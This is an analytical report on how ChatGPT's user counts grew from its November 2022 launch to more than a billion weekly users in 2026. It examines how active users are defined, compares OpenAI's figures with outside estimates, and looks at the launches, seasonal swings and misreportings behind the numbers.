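# ChatGPT's user growth from its 2022 launch to one billion users in 2026

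## What counts as a ChatGPT user, and who does the counting?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that uses a computer model to answer requests typed or spoken in ordinary language. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, opened it to the public in November 2022. It runs on a website and in phone apps, and most of its users pay nothing. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews that cites Bloomberg, gives OpenAI's figures for early December 2026. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, were paying. In February, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (Malik, 2026) reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, or about one in eighteen. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because the February subscriber figure leaves out more than nine million paying business users, and DoNews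 does not separate individual subscribers from business users for December.

ChatGPT user numbers come from three kinds of source. Company figures are those that OpenAI or its executives state publicly, usually rounded and often with "more than" in front. Press reports of internal figures give numbers that journalists obtained but OpenAI meant for its own staff or investors. Outside estimates come from firms such as Similarweb or Sensor Tower, which cannot see OpenAI's records and infer the number of users from samples of devices or from web traffic. Numbers from the three often differ, quite often because they count different things.

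### Daily, weekly and monthly users

An active user is someone who used a product at least once in a stated period. The period is one day for daily active users, seven days for weekly active users, and a month for monthly active users. Someone who uses the product five times in a week counts as one weekly active user.

Take ten people who have all signed up for a chatbot, and a month of exactly four weeks that begins on a Monday.

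| Habit | People | Active on the second Tuesday | Active in the second week | Active in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mondays and Thursdays | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sundays only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Once, on the first Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Once, on the last Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed up last year, never came back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

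The company could truthfully report ten sign-ups, nine monthly users, seven weekly users or two daily users. On a Thursday, the daily count would be five. The daily count averages a little over three across the second week, or about 45% of the weekly count. Analysts use that ratio to judge how often people return.

The monthly count can never be lower than the weekly one, since anyone active in a week is also active that month, and it can be much higher. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's AI assistant had more than 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly ones, according to a Verge report preserved in techyes' *Openai chatgpt 200 million weekly users*. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly figure with a rival's monthly figure therefore overstates the rival's relative size, possibly by a factor of two. News reports sometimes confuse the two measures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap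 Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users* correctly uses "weekly" in its headline but "monthly" in its text.

OpenAI is unusual in reporting weekly users. *The WAU effect*, an essay in the mobile app trade publication Mobile Dev Memo, found only one other consumer product on that scale with a weekly figure, Apple's App Store, and Apple publishes it irregularly. The essay suggests several possible motives. A weekly figure is hard to compare with other companies' figures. If many people use ChatGPT only in some weeks, the monthly count would be much larger than the weekly one, and revenue per user would look lower. A very large monthly count might also suggest that ChatGPT was running out of new people to reach.

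The essay also argues that weekly counts depend on timing. If a new feature brings both of the once-a-month people in the table back in the second week, the weekly count rises from seven to nine, while the monthly count stays at nine. A company that often releases new models and chooses which week to report can therefore show weekly growth that would barely appear in a monthly figure. The essay argues that OpenAI could do this, but it has no internal data on how many users drift away, and its suggestion that a weekly count near one billion might mean two billion or more a month is a guess.

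### Accounts and people

The total number of sign-ups can include accounts that have sat unused for years. The number of active users is a better guide to how many people use ChatGPT, but it still isn't an exact count of people.

The most specific description of OpenAI's method is in a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that OpenAI researchers and academics published in September 2025. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* summarises the footnote. The method counts distinct login credentials for people who log in and cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later, for people who don't. Someone who has a personal account and a work account, and also uses ChatGPT on a library computer without logging in, could be counted as three users. So could someone who never logs in and clears the browser's cookies twice in a week.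 The researchers acknowledged that the method can count more users than there are people.

Account sharing has the opposite effect, because a family of four using one login counts as one user. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far the two errors cancel out, and Radar Digital found no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. It also found no proof that anyone had manipulated the numbers. News reports still refer to users as people, as the Verge did with OpenAI's figure of 200 million in August 2024.

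### What OpenAI has defined and what it has not

For the data it releases to researchers, OpenAI counts a user as active if he or she sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count excludes users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. It covers the plans that individuals hold: Free, Go (a low-cost tier), Plus and Pro. A companion page, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, adds that the dataset excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool, and so probably underrepresents business and technical use. Outsiders can download the data, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released as *OpenAI Signals v3.0* with a separate document on method.

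The rule usefully excludes people who only open the app by accident, because it requires them to send a message. It also fixes the time window in advance, so nobody can pick a good week afterward. But the charts that use the rule show growth relative to July 2023, not the number of users, so they cannot be used to check the headline total.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a definition of that headline total. It is not clear whether users must send a message to be counted, whether minors and business accounts are included, or how the company removes duplicates. Radar Digital could not establish when the public figures began to include logged-out visitors, or whether the method in the 2025 footnote still applies. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) was vaguer still, citing "more than one billion active users" without giving a time period. A share prospectus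 would be the natural place for a definition, since investors expect companies to explain the measures they advertise. OpenAI has filed a draft, but it is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

One of OpenAI's counts is subject to an outside rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online search engines to publish their average monthly active recipients in the EU at least every six months. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that both the act and later guidance from the European Commission address what "active recipient" means. OpenAI reported an average of about 185.6 million monthly active recipients in the EU for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026. This figure is monthly and covers one feature in one region, so it can't be converted into a share of ChatGPT's weekly total.

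### Internal figures and outside estimates

Press reports of internal figures can reveal what a company would not choose to announce. When The Information reported in 2026 that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, its reporters relied on information that OpenAI had shared internally, and they could compare the number with the company's own target. But readers cannot see the source material, so they have to trust the reporter's summary, which may be imprecise ("nearly 900 million"). An internal figure also depends on how the company defines a user.

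OpenAI has had reasons to want a large user count. According to Radar Digital, it has used the 1.2 billion figure in material for advertisers, although advertisements reach fewer people than that because they run only on the Free and Go plans. In December 2026 Brockman, now the company's president, told staff to stop pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users and focus on revenue, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's account of the memo. This does not make the count false, but it is a reason to seek an independent estimate.

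Outside firms use their own methods to estimate how many people use ChatGPT. To estimate app users, a firm collects usage data from a sample of phones, calculates the share that opened the ChatGPT app in a given week, and applies that share to all phones in the country. If 15% of the phones in the sample opened the app, and the country has 40 million phones, the estimate is 6 million users. The hard part is finding a representative sample, because the phones in it may differ from those outside it. Firms estimate web traffic in a similar way, using visits to a site instead of app openings.

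*AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, by the marketing agency Graphite, shows how loose the resulting check can be. It compares Similarweb's estimates for September 2025 with the more than 800 million weekly users that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in October. Similarweb estimated 133 million weekly users on Android, 310 million weekly users on iOS and 459 million monthly visitors on the web. The total, 902 million, mixes weekly and monthly figures, but Graphite judged the two sources roughly consistent.

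That sum mixes weekly and monthly counts, and it counts people who use both the app and the website twice, as Graphite partly concedes. The weekly total would be about 443 million if every web visitor also used the app each week, and it could approach 902 million if none did. That range includes OpenAI's figure of 800 million, but it is wide enough to include 500 million as well. The split between iPhone and Android users is also odd, given that Android phones far outnumber iPhones worldwide.

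Graphite tested Similarweb's web data against eight sites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide. A high correlation shows that two series rise and fall together, but one can still be twice the size of the other. Graphite had no app data to test. Its author also states a commercial interest in AI looking large.

The choice of channel matters at least as much as the sample. Graphite estimates that 83% of AI sessions worldwide take place in mobile apps, so an estimate based on web traffic alone misses most of the activity. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports Sensor Tower's estimate of one billion monthly users in June 2026, but that figure covers only the app and leaves out people who use ChatGPT only in a browser. Still, it makes Mobile Dev Memo's guess of two billion look high, since another billion people a month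 would have to be using only the website.

### What "more than 800 million" allows

In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the true count could have been 801 million or 850 million. He was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference, and the count may have passed 800 million in an earlier week. Sources also differ on when it passed 700 million. On 4 August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the product was "on track to reach 700M" that week (reproduced in Willison, 2025), but according to the study that Radar Digital describes, the count was already above 700 million at the end of July.

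Growth rates calculated from such figures are uncertain because both the starting and ending numbers are imprecise. PYMNTS reported a rise of 33% between December 2024 and February 2025, from 300 million to 400 million. If both numbers were floors, and OpenAI was announcing only full hundreds of millions, the same two announcements could have followed a rise from 399 to 401 million or from 301 to 499 million. From the announcements alone, the growth could have been anything from almost nothing to about 66%, though the extremes are unlikely. More generally, for two floors *A* and *B* and a step *s* between announcements, the growth lies between *B*/(*A* + *s*) − 1 and (*B* + *s*)/*A* − 1.

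Mobile Dev Memo calculated that ChatGPT grew "just 12%" in two months in late 2025, from 800 million users at the start of October to 899 million at the start of December. The reported figures were "more than 800" million and "nearly 900" million, so the calculation used the lowest start and the highest end that the wording allowed. Growth from 840 million to 880 million would fit the wording just as well, and is less than 5%. The later figure also described mid-December, so the interval was longer than two months. Both choices made growth look faster, which weakened the essay's argument that it had slowed.

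Repeated figures are also hard to interpret, because the count may have stopped growing or may have added tens of millions of users without reaching the next round number. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work* that OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users on 27 February 2026 and was still using the same words on 17 April. The Chinese technology report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026) says the company announced more than 1.2 billion at its developer conference in late September, and *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) says an OpenAI product head gave 1.2 billion again on 2 November.

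Growth estimates are more reliable over longer periods, because the rounding error stays the same size while the growth accumulates. The reported weekly count rose from 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. If both figures were rounded down to the nearest 100 million, the count grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.5, so it roughly doubled in that year.

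## How did ChatGPT reach its first 100 million users?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", an early version that anyone could try for free. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Users could flag bad answers on the chat page, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for feedback. The company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong. Altman also called it "an early demo" that day, in a series of posts reproduced by Willison (2025).

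ChatGPT launched with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, although OpenAI had finished training a stronger successor, GPT-4, around August 2022. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI wanted to test its servers and software under real use before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. He had not expected the public to care much for the older model. OpenAI had even had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release.

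That recollection, almost four years after the launch, makes it sound more planned than Forbes did in February 2023. In a passage that Willison quotes, Forbes reported that Altman and colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Expectations were low in both accounts, and both may be true, since OpenAI could have hesitated over the chatbot and still found a use for it as a rehearsal.

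Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee quoted in Willison (2023). A year after the launch, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported.

### One million users in five days

On 5 December 2022, five days after launch, Brockman posted that ChatGPT had "just crossed 1 million users". The AI Daily Brief's *Happy Birthday ChatGPT!* (2023) reproduces the post. Entrepreneur India's *Internet Sensation ChatGPT Crosses 1 Million Users In 5 Days* reports that Altman announced the same milestone, and the press soon repeated it, including Mollman (2022) in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*. The figure comes from OpenAI and was ten times the highest guess in the betting pool.

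Neither executive defined a "user", but the definition mattered less then than it would later. Everyone who had ever used ChatGPT had done so within the past seven days, so the total number of users was the same as the weekly count, apart from any people who had signed up and never sent a message. Similarweb later estimated that the site had 2 million visits within its first week, or about two for each of the million users.

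### The estimate of 100 million

The claim that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users by January 2023 comes from UBS, a Swiss investment bank. Its research unit published a note on 1 February, which Fortune (2023) and many other outlets covered. The Reuters report, carried in Inquirer Business as *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), called the figure an estimate and named Similarweb as the source of UBS's data. None of this early coverage cites a monthly count from OpenAI.

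ChatGPT averaged about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level, according to Similarweb. The firm counts each unique visitor once in a given period, however often they visit. For December, UBS estimated about 57 million monthly users and six million daily users, according to Gizmodo. The press accounts do not explain how the bank converted daily visitors into monthly users, a step that greatly affects the estimate.

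ChatGPT's average of 13 million visitors a day in January 2023 adds up to about 403 million over the month, counting people again each day they returned. The number of monthly users could therefore have been anything from about 16 million, if the same people came every day, to 403 million, if nobody came back. The lower limit comes from the busiest day, 31 January, which had 15.7 million unique visitors according to Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*. UBS's estimate of 100 million implies that people used ChatGPT on about four days each, on average. The bank's December figures imply a little over three days, so its January estimate assumes that people were returning slightly more often.

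Website visits give a rough check on the number of users. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* put visits to the ChatGPT site at 266 million in December 2022, with growth of 131% the following month, which makes about 614 million in January. (Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* gives somewhat higher numbers, but they cover all of OpenAI's website.) Dividing December's visits by UBS's user estimate gives 4.7 visits per user, and Similarweb's own figures for August 2023 give 7.9. If the January rate was between the two, ChatGPT had between about 78 million and 131 million users that month.

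100 million was a reasonable estimate, but the true number could easily have been 80 million or 130 million. The check is also weaker than it looks, because nearly all the inputs come from Similarweb. If Similarweb's sample contained too many ChatGPT users, all these numbers would be too high.

CBS News' *ChatGPT is growing faster than TikTok* said that ChatGPT was "expected to have surpassed" 100 million users, and ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023) said that it had "likely reached" that number. UBS analyst Lloyd Walmsley told CBS that the next question was whether users would stay, since there might be "an element of people just coming to look".

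Media coverage soon dropped those qualifications. A week after UBS's note, TIME (2023) attributed the 100 million to "data from Similarweb", although the monthly figure was UBS's. By September, a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT traffic slips again for third month in a row* (2023), stated that ChatGPT had "reached 100 million monthly active users in January", without calling the figure an estimate. In November, The AI Daily Brief dated the milestone to 1 February, the day the note came out, and shortened the time taken to reach it from two months to six weeks. OpenAI later made the "fastest to 100 million" claim itself, but the January figure published at the time was a bank's estimate, not a company count.

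### Overloaded servers, a paid plan and a ban

OpenAI could not serve everyone who tried to use ChatGPT. Brockman recalled in the Stratechery interview that the login system became a major bottleneck, and that engineers hurried to move more efficient code from the research side into the public product. Carr reported that visitors were still seeing overload notices in early February 2023.

People who gave up after seeing the overload notice never sent a message, so a company count based on messages would leave them out. A firm that estimates web traffic might well include their visits, because the page had loaded. The capacity shortage probably held down real use in the first months, while the January estimate may include some people who never got through, though there are no public figures for how many.

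At the start of February, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription available first in the United States. Subscribers got faster responses and priority when the site was busy, and OpenAI said the revenue would help pay for computing. Outside estimates put the cost of running ChatGPT at about $700,000 a day, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Drops About 10% in Traffic as the Novelty Wears Off*. People could still use ChatGPT for free. The subscription could have increased the number of users by paying for more servers, or reduced it by making free users wait longer at busy times.

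Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service was unavailable there for most of April 2023. The halt had no obvious effect on worldwide traffic, which Similarweb estimated at nearly 1.7 billion visits in April and a record 1.8 billion in May.

### The fall in traffic in mid-2023

Visits then fell for three months in a row. The table combines estimates that Similarweb published between July and October 2023. The June figure is calculated from Similarweb's percentage change.

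| Month in 2023 | Worldwide visits to the ChatGPT website | Change from previous month | Unique visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1.8 billion | | |
| June | about 1.6 billion | −9.7% | down 5.7% |
| July | about 1.5 billion | −9.6% | 180 million |
| August | 1.43 billion | −3.2% | 180.5 million |
| September | about 1.5 billion | | |

Visits fell by about a fifth between May and August. The number of visitors fell less steeply than visits in June, and it rose slightly in August while visits were still falling. Part of the decline therefore came from people who still used ChatGPT but opened it less often, a change that a monthly user count would not show.

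The monthly percentages are rough estimates. Similarweb first estimated that traffic from the United States fell 10.3% in June. A month later, its *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month* (2023) put the June fall at 15%.

People offered three main explanations at the time. One, from Similarweb's July headline, was that the novelty had worn off. On this account, many people had tried a famous new product but had no lasting use for it, a possibility Walmsley had raised in February.

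School holidays were another possible explanation. *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023) reported the view that ChatGPT was losing young users. By August, Similarweb was also taking this idea seriously. It estimated that people aged 18 to 24 made up more than a quarter of ChatGPT's adult audience, and noted that Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, had blamed ChatGPT for lost business. Chegg's complaint is weak evidence, though, because the company's web traffic had already fallen by 19.1% in the year to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched.

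The last explanation was that users had moved from the website to the new phone app. OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May, just before the decline began, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT website traffic has fallen for the first time* noted that the traffic figures did not include app use. Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, gave the same explanation when visits to its website fell by 32% in June, according to *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst* (Gordon, 2023). Similarweb later agreed that app growth had more than made up for Character.AI's losses on the web.

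A shift to phone apps doesn't explain the drop in ChatGPT's website traffic well. Similarweb estimated that the apps had only about six million monthly users in August, against 180.5 million visitors to the website. Monthly website visits had fallen by roughly 370 million since May. For the apps to account for the whole drop, each app user would have had to make about 62 fewer website visits a month, or two a day. Some heavy users may have done so, but it is very unlikely that six million people did.

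The autumn figures fit the school calendar better. According to Similarweb, American visits peaked at 187.5 million in April, fell to 137.4 million at their summer low, and recovered to 164.3 million in September, when classes resumed. By mid-October, weekly traffic was within 4% of its spring peak in the United States and within 10% worldwide. The share of American users aged 18 to 24 also fell, from close to 30% in April to below 27% by July. At Character.AI, nearly 60% of users were in that age group, and their share held steady over the summer. That suggests ChatGPT lost students because they had no homework, and not simply because young people go online less in the holidays.

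Still, students cannot have caused the whole decline. If each age group's share of visits matched its share of users, visits by Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by about a third from April to the summer low, and visits by older adults fell by about a quarter. This estimate is rough and leaves out schoolchildren, whom Similarweb does not track, but older students and teachers alone cannot explain a fall of a quarter among people over 24.

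Novelty probably explains some of the rest. Worldwide traffic did not start setting new records until May 2024, a year after the first peak, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 3 Billion Visits in September* (2024). If holidays had been the only problem, traffic should have passed the old peak soon after students returned. The autumn recovery rules out the possibility that the public had tried chatbots and was now giving them up. Similarweb conceded in October that interest in AI chat was "not dying out after all" and suggested that improvements to ChatGPT might also have helped.

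### The first weekly figure

On 6 November 2023, at OpenAI's first developer conference, Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users. *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023) and Forrester's *OpenAI Holds First Developer Conference* both reported the number. It was OpenAI's first public count of weekly users, and the company's later totals continue from it.

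UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Ten months later it had 100 million weekly users, which means its monthly total had grown beyond 100 million.

Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's website had 180.5 million visitors in August, so a weekly count of 100 million in November would be a little over half of that monthly figure. Meta's assistant had a similar ratio of weekly to monthly users in 2024. If about half of ChatGPT's monthly users were active in a given week of January 2023, the weekly count was around 50 million then and doubled by November. The January count may have been lower, because many people try a new product once and don't return.

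That comparison sets an outside estimate of monthly users against a company figure for weekly users, so the doubling is only approximate. The outside monthly estimates alone rose about 80%, from 100 million users in January to 180.5 million website visitors in August, despite the summer dip.

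## What took ChatGPT from 100 million to 800 million weekly users?

OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users grew eightfold in the 23 months after Altman first announced it. It rose by an average of about 30 million users a month, but very unevenly. The table lists the round numbers that OpenAI or its executives announced, with the average monthly gain since the previous number.

| Date | Weekly users | Speaker and occasion | Added per month since previous row |
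|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | 100 million | Sam Altman, OpenAI's first developer conference | |
| 29 August 2024 | more than 200 million | OpenAI statement, first reported by Axios | 10 million |
| Early October 2024 | more than 250 million | OpenAI, announcing $6.6 billion of funding | about 45 million |
| 4 December 2024 | more than 300 million | Altman, DealBook Summit in New York | about 24 million |
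| 20 February 2025 | 400 million | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, to CNBC | 39 million |
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI, announcing $40 billion of funding | 78 million |
| 4 August 2025 | about 700 million | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, in a post on X | 48 million |
| 6 October 2025 | more than 800 million | Altman, developer conference in San Francisco | 48 million |

ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 100 million between 20 February and 31 March 2025, a gain of about 78 million a month. The interval was 39 days, or 1.28 months at an average of 30.4 days a month, and 100 ÷ 1.28 = 78.

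That result depends heavily on the starting date. Lightcap gave the 400 million figure in a CNBC interview, reproduced in Newsio's *OpenAI tops 400 million users despite DeepSeek’s emergence* (2025), but TipRanks' *OpenAI COO says ChatGPT recently crossed 400M WAU* (2025) quotes a post in which he said ChatGPT had "recently crossed" that number. If it crossed 400 million on 1 February, the interval grows to 58 days and the gain shrinks to 52 million a month.

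The autumn of 2024 has the same problem. OpenAI gave the figure of 250 million with its funding news in early October, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, repeated it on Bloomberg TV on 28 October, according to PYMNTS (2024). Growth between the 250 million and 300 million announcements sped up if measured from Friar's interview, but slowed down if measured from the funding news. A week before Altman announced 300 million, a person familiar with the company was still giving CNBC the 250 million figure, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s active user count soars to 300 million people per week* (2024). ChatGPT almost certainly did not gain 50 million users in that week. The table gives announcement dates, and the count may have passed each number weeks earlier.

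Longer intervals give a steadier picture.

| Period | Added per month | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 10 million | 7% |
| August to December 2024 | 31 million | 14% |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | 52 million | 14% |
| March to August 2025 | 48 million | 8% |
| August to October 2025 | 48 million | 7% |

ChatGPT grew fastest in percentage terms between late August 2024 and the end of March 2025. After that, it added about as many users each month as before, but to a much larger base. An explanation of the growth therefore has to account for the faster pace from autumn 2024, which nothing OpenAI launched after March 2025 could have caused.

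In the post Willison reproduces, Turley wrote that the count was four times higher than a year earlier, which puts it at about 175 million in early August 2024. That fits the rest of the series, since reaching 200 million by 29 August would have taken a gain of about 30 million a month, in line with the rate that autumn. OpenAI also said the count had grown 2.5-fold in the year to August 2024, according to the CNBC report in Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). That implies roughly 70 million weekly users in August 2023, three months before the first public figure. The 700 million included business accounts as well as free, individual and education plans, according to the same report.

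### Better models for free users, from May 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, and made it free to use within limits. Until then, free users had been on GPT-3.5, the model generation ChatGPT launched with. People who had tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and been disappointed now had a reason to try it again.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says more than 200 million people use ChatGPT every week* noted that the doubling came after OpenAI had opened more features to people who don't pay. The company's figures aren't enough to confirm a link, because the table has none between November 2023 and late August 2024. The count could have climbed evenly over those ten months, or stayed flat until May and then doubled.

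About 350 million people used OpenAI's services in June 2024, up from around 100 million in March, according to a New York Times report on internal documents, quoted in Willison (2024). If both numbers are right, monthly users more than tripled in three months, and GPT-4o was released midway through that period.

The March number is hard to believe, though. ChatGPT already had 100 million *weekly* users in November 2023, so it would have had to lose many users over the winter for its monthly total to be no higher than that in March. More likely, the March and June totals were counted differently, perhaps because only the June total included people who weren't logged in.

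The June figure of 350 million monthly users looks more reliable. The 200 million weekly users in late August were 57% of that, close to the ratio of just over half in the 2023 figures. If the ratio was also 57% in November 2023, 100 million weekly users would have meant about 175 million monthly users, and the monthly total would have doubled by June rather than more than tripled.

Web traffic is better evidence on timing, because Similarweb estimated record visits in May 2024, the month GPT-4o was released. Visits had also peaked in May the year before, so some of the rise may have been seasonal. Of the product changes before 2025, the free release of GPT-4o is still the most likely to have brought in new users, although nobody has published a daily or weekly count that would show how many.

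### School and web search, autumn 2024

The next 50 million had no obvious product behind them. Engadget's *ChatGPT added 50 million weekly users in just two months* suggested that pupils and students had gone back to school. (The two announcements were in fact only about five weeks apart.)

The 2023 figures make this plausible. American visits to the ChatGPT site rose by about 20% between that summer's low and September, and the step from 200 million to 250 million weekly users was a 25% rise. But visits probably vary more with the seasons than weekly users do, and the rest of the world doesn't share the American school calendar. The return to class could still explain a good part of that step, but not why the count kept rising at the same percentage rate through the winter.

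Web search looks like a better explanation at first. It makes a chatbot useful for news, prices and sports scores, which people check every day. OpenAI announced ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, and that December The Verge's *ChatGPT now has over 300 million weekly users* mentioned it among the new features.

Search could not have caused the growth to 300 million weekly users, because Altman announced that figure twelve days before free users got access to search. At first only paying subscribers could use it. OpenAI opened it to logged-in free users on Monday 16 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024). There were roughly 10 million subscribers, according to the internal documents in The New York Times, and nearly all of them must have been using ChatGPT already.

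For the period after 16 December, the only known connection is timing. The number of weekly users rose by about 39 million a month between early December and 20 February, compared with 31 million a month over the autumn. That difference is small enough that imprecise dates alone could explain it.

Many people may also have been using ChatGPT as a search engine before it had a search feature. *ChatGPT releases a search engine* (Confino, 2024) cites a survey of 1,300 people by the investment firm Evercore. In September 2024, 8% of them preferred ChatGPT to Google for search, up from 1% in June. The September figure is rough because it represents only about 100 people, but Evercore finished the survey weeks before the search feature came out.

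When Lightcap gave the February figure in the CNBC interview, he spoke of "natural progression" and word of mouth rather than any single feature. People saw their friends use ChatGPT and gradually found uses of their own. This probably accounts for much of the growth, and it would explain why growth continued in months with no big launch. But word of mouth alone doesn't fit the figures well. If each user recruits new ones at a steady rate, percentage growth should stay about the same until there are few new people left to reach. Instead, the growth rate doubled in autumn 2024. Either users began recommending ChatGPT more often, perhaps because the free version had improved, or something else was also bringing people in.

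Competition did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth in these months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention with a new AI model in January 2025, and ChatGPT passed 400 million weekly users soon afterward.

### The image generator of March 2025

In late March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. It could put legible text into pictures and was good at copying visual styles. Many people used it to redraw photographs of themselves in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and posted the results on social media.

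OpenAI published more about the response to ChatGPT's image generator than about the response to any other feature. Altman wrote on 31 March that a million people had signed up in one hour, according to Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025). A few days later, Lightcap said that more than 130 million users had made over 700 million images, according to TechBriefly's *ChatGPT hits 700 million users and counting* (2025). Those users were about a quarter of the weekly total at the time and had made an average of five or six images each.

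The measured jump was in sign-ups and pictures, and the image generator's effect on weekly users is much less clear. The dates cast doubt on the link that TechBriefly and others have drawn between the tool and the 500 million figure. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), which contains the figure, came out on 31 March, just as the company was rolling out the image generator to free users. A weekly count published that day covers the days before it, when most of the 500 million could not yet use the tool. Some people may have signed up or subscribed early because of the pictures, but most of the rise from 400 million to 500 million must have had other causes.

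The effect of the picture craze should show up after March. A million sign-ups in an hour is far faster than ChatGPT's average gain of 1.6 million weekly users per day between April and early August. But that average amounts to 48 million a month, slightly below the 52 million a month before April. The craze may have brought in tens of millions of people in April who stayed, with slower growth in May, June and July. It may equally have brought in many people who made a few pictures and left. OpenAI gave no new round number between 31 March and 4 August, so its figures fit both explanations.

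Messages grew faster than users. Users sent a billion messages a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by summer 2025, according to an Axios report cited in TechRadar's *Google should be worried* (2025). In early August, OpenAI put the number at more than three billion. Daily messages per weekly user therefore rose from about 3.3 to about 4.3, or by nearly a third. If many people came only once, to make a cartoon portrait, they would have lowered this average, but heavier use by everyone else more than made up for it.

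### Did ChatGPT have 800 million weekly users in April 2025?

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users, but many articles and charts say it reached that number in April. The April claim comes from Altman's 11 April interview at the TED conference in Vancouver, although he did not say it there.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman how many users ChatGPT had, mentioning a "shocking number" Altman had given him backstage. In the transcript in Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*, Altman replied that "the last time we said was 500 million weekly actives" and that the number was growing very rapidly. Anderson then said Altman had told him that something had "doubled in just a few weeks", and wondered aloud whether this meant computing power. Altman answered only that he had said it privately. Anderson apologised for misremembering, and neither said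 what had doubled. In a second transcript, The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025), which differs slightly, Anderson also connects the doubling with computing.

Several minutes later, Anderson asked about people leaving OpenAI's safety team. Altman defended the company's record and said "something like 10 percent of the world uses our systems now a lot". He didn't specify a time period, and he said "our systems" rather than ChatGPT.

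Three days after the interview, Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says '10% of the world now uses our systems'*, converted the remark into approximately 800 million users for Fortune, and noted that OpenAI had not yet responded to a request to confirm it. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and Lightcap had described 400 million weekly users in February as "5% of the world". Doubling the February figure also gives 800 million, so the remarks about doubling and 10% seemed to confirm each other. But the most recent company figure was already 500 million, which would double to 1 billion.

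Later reports dropped the caveats. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (2025) reported that Altman had "revealed" 800 million weekly active users. At the end of May, the venture capital firm BOND published *Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), a long slide deck on AI that includes a chart of ChatGPT's weekly users reaching 800 million in April. A note in small type under the chart calls the last point an estimate based on the TED interview, but a summary version near the front of the deck cites only "Company disclosures". Euronews (2025) covered the deck in June and reported as fact that ChatGPT had reached 800 million users by April.

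OpenAI's own figures from the following months don't fit a total of 800 million. On 8 May, four weeks after TED, Altman told a US Senate committee in written testimony that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). That wording doesn't rule out 800 million, but he was telling senators how widely people used the product and would probably have given the higher figure if it were accurate.

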